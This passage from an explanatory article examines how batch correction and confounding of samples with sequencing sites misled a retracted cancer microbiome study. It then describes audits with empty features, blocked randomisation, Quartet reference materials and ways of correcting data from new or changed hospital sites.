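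The agreement with ConQuR does not resolve either problem, because ConQuR started from the same raw counts and corrected for the same centres. Sepich-Poore and colleagues also ran negative controls, and performance dropped when they shuffled the labels or the counts. But for Voom-SNM they shuffled the corrected table they had already published, so these controls could not detect whether the correction itself had leaked label information into the data.

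### How an empty feature can acquire a value

The log transform offers one route by which an empty feature can come to predict a label. Voom calculates roughly

value = log₂( (count + 0.5) / (total + 1) × 1,000,000 )

where "total" is the number of microbial reads in the sample. The 0.5 is there because zero has no logarithm. When the count is zero, the value depends only on the total.

Suppose that the 1,200 patients from hospitals A and B have had samples sequenced, and A's machine produces ten times as many microbial reads as B's:

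| | Total reads | Reads of the virus | Value after the transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000,000 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hospital B | 100,000 | 0 | 2.3 |

A classifier that labels patients with low values as diseased would be right for 83.3% of them, even though none of them has the virus it relies on. Subtracting each hospital's average would remove the difference between hospitals, but totals can also vary with disease within a hospital, for example if tumours yield more human reads that are mistaken for microbial ones than healthy tissue does.

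Austin and Korem (2025), who had both co-written the reply, defended the correction with a similar argument in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*. They studied the centred log-ratio, which divides each value by the geometric mean of its sample before taking the logarithm. In simulated data where the geometric mean differed between two groups, the transform turned an empty feature into a perfect predictor of the group. The transform handles each sample separately and doesn't use labels, so it can't leak them.

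They then applied the transform to the four examples in the critics' paper. It produced significant differences in three, including the shrimp virus, but not in *Mulikevirus*. In one of the three, the raw data already differed between the cancers, contrary to what Gihawi and colleagues had reported. Austin and Korem also objected that the all-zero test still contained information, because the corrected values could legitimately reflect the rest of each sample.

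Austin and Korem are right that a signal in an empty feature does not prove that labels leaked, but this does little to support the original study. If the shrimp virus feature reflected the sample's total reads or diversity, the classifier had learned nothing about the virus, and both measures may depend on the sequencing centre or on human DNA misidentified as microbial. Austin and Korem warn against interpreting such features biologically, and say they have not validated the original findings or ruled out a leak.

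The log transform also does not explain the identical values. Totals of 100,000 and 101,000 reads give values of 2.32 and 2.31, so 71 tumours could share a value to nine decimal places only if their totals were practically the same. Presumably, a later step made different values identical.

A site correction that pools information across features can introduce information about cancer type into the data, even if it never received the cancer labels. Suppose it estimates that one centre's values are 0.3 too high on average and subtracts 0.3 from every genus there. A genus that had the same value everywhere is now 0.3 lower at that centre. If every adrenal cancer sample came from that centre, the lower value becomes a sign of adrenal cancer, though also of any other cancer the centre sequenced. A further adjustment for each hospital could narrow the signal to fewer cancers. This example is an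 illustration and doesn't describe what SNM did.

### The retractions

*Nature* retracted the study on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. The editors wrote that expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. They did not say whether the counts or the correction was decisive. Rob Knight, who led the study, said that the retraction was warranted but that the major conclusions are true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

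More than a dozen other studies had reused the data. One had used the corrected values to predict patients' survival and drug response. Its authors withdrew it in Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025), *Retraction Note*, after they reanalysed their data with an updated pipeline and could not reproduce the results.

Other papers remain in print with warnings. A journal issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study that linked microbes to survival in adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer with the 71 identical values, and the study's authors agreed to reanalyse their data. Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues (2025) published a *Correction* to a study of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. They cautioned that the particular microbial genera may be uncertain but suggested that the overall conclusions may still hold, though they did not report a new analysis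 to support this.

### Reanalyses in 2025 and 2026

Later studies found far fewer cancers with a microbial signature. *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (2025), whose authors include two of the original critics, examined 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer in a separate collection from Genomics England. Only colorectal tumours had microbial communities distinct enough to identify the site of the cancer reliably. Salzberg, another of the critics, and colleagues went back to The Cancer Genome Atlas and analysed 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types. They found no association with microbes for many of these types, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*.

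*Revisiting the cancer microbiome using PRISM* (Ghaddar, Blaser and De, 2025) similarly found rich microbial communities in tumours of the digestive tract and relatively few microbes in other cancers. It also found few microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas and suggests that the archive's sequencing settings may be responsible. Because of that possibility, failing to find microbes in the archive is weaker evidence that they were absent from the tumours.

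However, Sepich-Poore and colleagues could still tell 24 cancer types apart after much stricter filtering of human reads. With ConQuR-corrected data, average accuracy across the cancer types was between 79% and 83% for tumours. They also found differences between cancers in uncorrected data within every centre they analysed.

*Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared these newer counts with those from Salzberg's group. For 19 or 20 of the 24 cancer types, depending on the direction of the comparison, a cancer's profile in one data set was closer to the same cancer's profile in the other data set than to those of different cancers. Ma and colleagues concluded that the signatures are biological and not artefacts of processing.

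That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Both groups analysed sequences from the same archive, so contamination at a hospital or a difference between sequencing centres would appear in both sets of counts. Their agreement makes an error in either group's software less likely but does not rule out a site signal in the samples. Training on samples from some hospitals and testing on samples from others would be more informative, at least for cancers sampled at several hospitals.

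Ma and colleagues also checked the counts against known infections. Both data sets identified human papillomavirus well in head and neck cancer, but did poorly on *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B virus in liver cancer. For Epstein–Barr virus in stomach cancer, the counts from Salzberg's group identified many of the infected tumours, while those from Sepich-Poore and colleagues identified none.

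### Running the whole pipeline on empty features

An auditor should run the whole pipeline on features known to be empty while keeping the real features in place. The random-feature check in the last section replaces every feature, so it could miss the log-transform route, which depends on samples differing systematically in their totals. Those differences disappear if every count is zero or every sample's counts come from the same random distribution.

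For count data, the auditor adds a few dozen features with a count of zero in every sample before the first processing step, which leaves the totals unchanged. The auditor then runs the pipeline as usual, except for stopping any filter from deleting the added features, and trains the usual classifier on those features alone. The classifier's AUC would be exactly 0.5 on the raw zeros, so a consistently higher AUC after processing means that the pipeline has added information to them.

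Adding the processing steps one at a time helps to find the source:

| What the auditor runs | Result on the empty features | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Log transform only | AUC above 0.5 | A property of the whole sample, such as its total reads |
| Transform and site correction | AUC rises further, but not within single sites | Site information added by the correction |
| The same, with labels shuffled within each site before the correction | AUC within sites stays above 0.5 | Labels leaking through the pipeline |

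In the first case, the auditor still has to find out why the totals differ. If the totals vary with the sequencing centre or the read length, the classifier is using a shortcut even though no label has leaked.

Tissue images have no zero counts, but patches of empty glass can serve the same purpose. Suppose hospitals A and B have identical scanners, and the disease raises one coordinate of the tissue embeddings by 1 unit. Because A has more diseased patients, its tissue averages 0.67 higher than B's. Mean-centring fitted to the tissue therefore subtracts 0.67 more at A than at B. If the auditor applies the same correction to the glass patches, which were alike at both hospitals, A's patches end up 0.67 lower than B's. A classifier could then diagnose 83.3% of the patients correctly from empty glass, even though the correction didn't use any diagnoses.

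With real scanners, the glass patches will usually differ between hospitals even before correction, so the auditor should compare the scores before and after. A higher score after correction means the correction made the diagnosis easier to predict from patches that contain no tissue.

The empty-feature test would not have caught the human reads that Kraken counted as bacteria, because those reads were present before the correction. Finding them required a better human reference genome. Anyone auditing a similar data set would also need samples with known infections or an independent measurement of the same tumours.

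## Collecting data and admitting new sites so that less correction is needed

Ten cancer types in the disputed microbiome data came from a single sequencing centre, and no correction could remove the resulting confounding. It is better to prevent such confounding before measuring the samples.

In 2012 two statisticians tested how the distribution of tumour types across batches affects a predictor. They took gene activity data from two breast cancer studies, grouped the samples into batches by processing date, and trained predictors to recognise tumours with oestrogen receptors. When the batches had the same mix of tumours, training on one batch and testing on another lowered median accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. They then trained predictors with all the receptor-positive tumours from one batch and all the receptor-negative tumours from another. These predictors did well on new tumours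 with the same pairing of batch and receptor status, but much worse on tumours with the opposite pairing.

Deleting the measurements most affected by batch helped a lot in one study and only slightly in the other. Knowing which measurements were affected in one study also didn't help identify them in the other. When the statisticians flagged 60% of the measurements in each study, 36% were flagged in both, which is exactly the overlap expected by chance.

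### Blocked randomisation and records

Suppose a laboratory has 24 patients' samples and 24 controls to put on six chips that hold eight samples each. In blocked randomisation, it randomly assigns four patients' samples and four controls to each chip, then randomises their positions. Cramér's V between chip and diagnosis is then exactly 0. Randomising all 48 samples without blocks would typically give a V of about 0.3. The laboratory can treat processing dates and reagent lots the same way. The random choice within blocks also gives some protection against causes that nobody thought to list.

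Model developers can't assign patients to hospitals at random, but they can recruit both diseased and healthy people at every hospital and randomise the later steps. For example, if two hospitals send tissue to one laboratory, the laboratory can stain and scan their samples in mixed batches, though this won't undo differences in how the hospitals preserved the tissue.

The 2010 survey of nine genomic data sets also advised laboratories to record changes in staff, reagents and storage, and to pass the records to the analysts. For tissue images, that means recording the staining date and stain lot as well as saving the file headers.

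### The Quartet project

In a confounded design, no material is measured in every batch. Including shared reference samples in each batch solves this problem. The Quartet project makes such samples from the cells of a Chinese father, mother and their identical twin daughters. It extracted DNA, RNA, proteins and small molecules from the same cell cultures and stored each material in more than 1,000 vials (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-omics data integration using ratio-based quantitative profiling with Quartet reference materials*).

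In most tests, laboratories measured three samples from each family member per batch. The project's signal-to-noise score compares the differences between people with the differences between repeat samples from one person, and a score near 0 means the two are about equal. Scores for single batches ranged from 8.7 to 31.0 for RNA and from 0.9 to 30.5 for proteins. Two makes of RNA sequencer had nearly the same average score, 20.4 and 19.5, so laboratory practice seemed to matter more than the machine.

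The project corrects the data by dividing each measurement by the same feature's value in a reference sample from the same batch. If a gene's true level is 30 in a patient and 20 in the reference, a laboratory whose instrument triples everything will read 90 and 60, and the ratio will still be 1.5. The calculation doesn't need the patient's diagnosis, but it assumes that laboratories differ by a multiplier. If a laboratory's instrument instead adds a background of 20 to both true levels, the ratio falls to 50 / 40 = 1.25.

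*Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ratios with six other corrections. Samples from one twin were the reference, and samples from the other three family members were the study groups. In the balanced test, each of 15 batches contributed one sample from each of the three. In the confounded test, each batch contributed samples from only one of the three, with five batches for each person. Every batch in both tests also included the reference twin.

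ComBat and mean-centring grouped the balanced samples perfectly by person, but did no better than chance on the confounded ones. Ratios worked well on both. Yu and colleagues also trained models on nine batches to predict sex and age, and tested them on six later batches. With the balanced design, the models did equally well without correction. With the confounded design, ComBat, mean-centring and Harmony were no better than no correction, while ratios, SVA and one version of RUV did well.

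SVA's success is surprising, because it should fail when batch and group coincide. It may have succeeded because each person had five batches, and the differences among those five could show what technical variation looked like. Two hospitals with one diagnosis each provide no such comparison. Leakage may also have raised SVA's score, because the method is given the study groups so that it can preserve the differences between them.

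The prediction test was easy because the test samples came from the same three people as the training samples, so a model only had to recognise the person. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper bound. They also cite an earlier simulation in which every method, including ratios, performed worse under strong confounding. Both Quartet papers come from the team that makes the reference materials.

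When Zheng and colleagues varied the balance in steps, ratios grouped the samples almost perfectly at every step. The uncorrected data scored best under extreme confounding, but only because each batch held one person, so grouping the samples by batch also grouped them by person.

Three reference samples in a run of 96 add about 3% to the cost. Even one helps, but its random error then carries over to every other sample in the batch when their values are divided by it. Averaging three cuts the variance of that error to a third. Ratios don't work for features missing from the reference, such as male-specific genes when the reference sample comes from a woman, and they can't correct old data sets that never included a reference.

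### Reference slides for a model

The equivalent for pathology is to scan one set of slides at every site. The analyst then estimates the site shift by subtracting the slides' average embedding at the training site from their average at the new site. Subtraction is needed instead of division because embedding coordinates can be zero or negative.

The set should cover every tissue type and diagnosis that the model handles, because a scanner may shift them in different directions. If tumour and normal slides shift by clearly different amounts, subtracting one average won't correct both. The slides would then be more useful as paired training images, as in the Oslo experiments.

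### Balancing by leaving patients out

If the data already exist, a developer can lower V by discarding patients. For hospitals A and B, the smallest groups are the 100 healthy people at A and the 100 diseased people at B. Keeping 100 patients in each of the four cells brings V to 0 but leaves only 400 of the 1,200. Partial balancing costs less:

| Kept in each large cell | Patients left | V | Accuracy from hospital alone | Effective sample size |
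|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,200 | 0.67 | 83% | 667 |
| 300 | 800 | 0.50 | 75% | 600 |
| 200 | 600 | 0.33 | 67% | 533 |
| 100 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 400 |

Discarding any patient lowers the effective sample size, *N* × (1 − V²), so an analyst who only wants to estimate a difference should keep all patients and include a site term. For a predictive model, discarding patients may be worthwhile because the model can then no longer use the hospital to help fit the training labels.

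Another option is to keep all 1,200 patients and count each patient in the two small cells five times. For a simple comparison of averages, this balances the cells and gives an effective sample size of 667. A large network, however, might memorise the 200 patients counted five times.

To check whether subsampling helps, the developer can again set aside 40 patients from each cell as a balanced test set, then train one model on the remaining 1,040 patients and another on the 240 left after balancing. If the second model does better on the test set, the shortcut was hurting performance more than discarding the data did. This is most likely when the disease is hard to detect and the hospital is easy to identify.

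If the smallest cell has only a few patients, it is better to recruit more people for it than to discard patients from the larger cells. In this example, adding 100 healthy people from A and 100 diseased people from B would double the largest balanced set, from 400 to 800, because the data already include the patients to match them.

### Correcting the first patient from a new site

A new hospital has no site average yet, and its first patient has no diagnosis. Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2014), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, get around this by learning the correction entirely from the training set:

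1. Run SVA on the training data, and store how strongly each feature responds to each hidden factor.
2. Subtract the hidden factors and train the classifier on the cleaned data.
3. Add one new sample to the training data and repeat the decomposition, with the feature weights from step 1, to estimate the sample's value for each factor.
4. Subtract those factors from the new sample, using the stored responses, and classify it.

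New samples are added one at a time, because a large group of them would resemble one another and distort the decomposition. A faster version replaces step 3 with a fixed formula. It took 1.3 seconds for 100 samples instead of 134 seconds, but was somewhat less accurate.

Frozen SVA improved accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points in five of nine gene-activity studies and had no clear effect in the other four. In simulations, the benefit faded once the correlation between batch and outcome passed 0.85. But Parker and colleagues split each real study at random, so the "new" samples came from the same batches as the training samples, which is an easier test than data from a new hospital. *Combining location-and-scale batch effect adjustment with data cleaning by latent factor adjustment* notes that the method needs the new data to have the same sources of variation as the training data. Frozen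 SVA therefore has no stored correction for a scanner that no training hospital used.

ComBat with a fixed reference batch can correct data from an unfamiliar scanner, but it needs data from a group of patients at the new site to estimate the scanner's shift and scale. *Site effects how-to and when* warns that ComBat may be unreliable with fewer than 20 people in a data set.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the reference-batch option for ComBat, compared it with frozen SVA on a 50-gene signature of the activity of EGFR, a growth-factor receptor. They used the signature to predict how breast cancer cell lines would respond to erlotinib, which blocks EGFR. The predictions correlated with the actual response at 0.42 after reference-batch ComBat and −0.09 after frozen SVA. The EGFR training data were only 12 samples of laboratory-grown cells, which gave frozen SVA little chance to learn the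 variation in new samples. Ordinary ComBat reached 0.36, but it altered the training data so much that only 20 of the 50 genes stayed the same when the test set changed.

The third option is for the new site to measure a small calibration set of specimens that the training site has already measured. *Batch adjustment by reference alignment (BARA)* (Gradin, Lindstedt and Johansson, 2019) uses a few such samples to align a new batch with the main patterns of variation in the training data. It reports consistently high accuracy with three kinds of prediction model.

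| Method | Needed from the new site before the first prediction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen SVA | Only the new patient's own measurements | It can't remove kinds of variation that the training data lack |
| ComBat with a fixed reference batch | About 20 patients or more | It can mistake a different disease mix for a site effect |
| Local calibration set | A few specimens also measured at the training site | It misses differences that arise before the shared specimens reach the site |

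All three only make the new data resemble the training data, so the hospital still needs local patients with confirmed diagnoses to check whether the predictions are right.

### When the new site has a different disease mix

Suppose a disease raises a feature from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model classifies anyone with a value above 0.5 as diseased. Half the people in the reference batch are ill, so its average is 0.5. A new hospital has an identical machine, but only a tenth of its patients are ill, so its average is 0.1. The new hospital's data need no correction, but a shift-only correction without labels adds 0.4 to every value. This raises the share of healthy people classified as diseased from 16% to 42%.

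In *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction*, Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues (2014) found this problem in a widely used test that sorts breast tumours into five subtypes. They rescaled the data of 198 patients together and recorded each patient's subtype. They then repeated this with random groups of 40, varying the share of tumours without oestrogen receptors. Agreement with the original subtypes was close to its highest when that share matched the full group's 32%. With other mixes, the same patient often got a different subtype from the same measurements.

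*Microarray Normalization Revisited for Reproducible Breast Cancer Biomarkers* reports a larger example, in which applying ComBat across 38 studies raised the error rate for receptor status from 10.3% to 18.2%. The paper attributes the increase to data that did not meet ComBat's requirements. Differences in receptor status between the studies would have had the same effect.

Patil and colleagues keep a patient's result from depending on who else is in the group by checking only which of two genes is more active within the same sample. Five such comparisons gave subtypes similar to the original test's. A batch effect that raises the measured activity of one gene in a pair can still reverse the comparison. Frozen SVA and calibration on shared specimens also don't depend on the new hospital's disease mix.

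If the hospital knows which of its first patients are healthy, it can also fit the correction using only healthy people from both sites. *ComBat-Predict enhances generalizability of neuroimaging models to new sites* describes an extension of ComBat that came close to the standard version's results with fewer than five people from the new site, or with a different mix of diagnoses. This agreement does not show that either version estimated the scanner effect correctly.

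### When an existing site changes

A software update, a replacement lamp or a new lot of stain can change a hospital's images and create a new batch, even though the recorded site stays the same. Yu and colleagues cite a case in which a laboratory changed a solution, which shifted patients' calculated risk and led to incorrect treatment decisions. Such changes can also make stored corrections unreliable. *Evaluating Transferability of ComBat Harmonization of Diffusion Tensor Magnetic Resonance Imaging Data* tests the reuse of ComBat's estimates for new people on scanners already in the data, which makes sense only while those scanners stay the same.

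Repeated scans of the same specimens can reveal when an update changes a model's scores. Suppose a laboratory scans ten reference slides every week and runs the model on them. In normal weeks, each slide's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the average of the ten has a standard deviation of 0.0063. An alarm that goes off when the average shifts by more than three times that, or 0.019, would go off by chance about once in seven years. If an update raised every score by 0.03, the first weekly check would have a 96% chance of catching it.

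Monitoring patients' scores instead would be far less sensitive. If the standard deviation of scores between patients is 0.3, the weekly average of 50 patients has a standard deviation of 0.042, and the same kind of alarm would have only about a 1% chance of catching the update in any one week. A real change in who comes to the hospital could also set it off.

In practice, the ten slides share that day's conditions, so their errors are not independent. The laboratory should therefore base the alarm threshold on how much the average varies from week to week during a stable period. The slides should include diseased, healthy and borderline cases. Zheng and colleagues found that good agreement between repeats of one reference sample did not guarantee that a laboratory could tell different people apart. Similarly, a scanner that blurred every slide in the same way would look consistent.

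To detect a change in staining, the laboratory also has to cut and stain a fresh slice from a stored block of tissue. Stained slides fade, which can look like scanner drift, so it helps to keep a second set in the dark and scan it only when scans of the first set suggest drift.

If both sets have shifted, the laboratory should give the scanner a new batch name from the date of the change. The software version in the file headers may help identify that date. The laboratory can then use the reference slides to estimate a new correction and rerun the model for any patients whose slides were scanned since the change.
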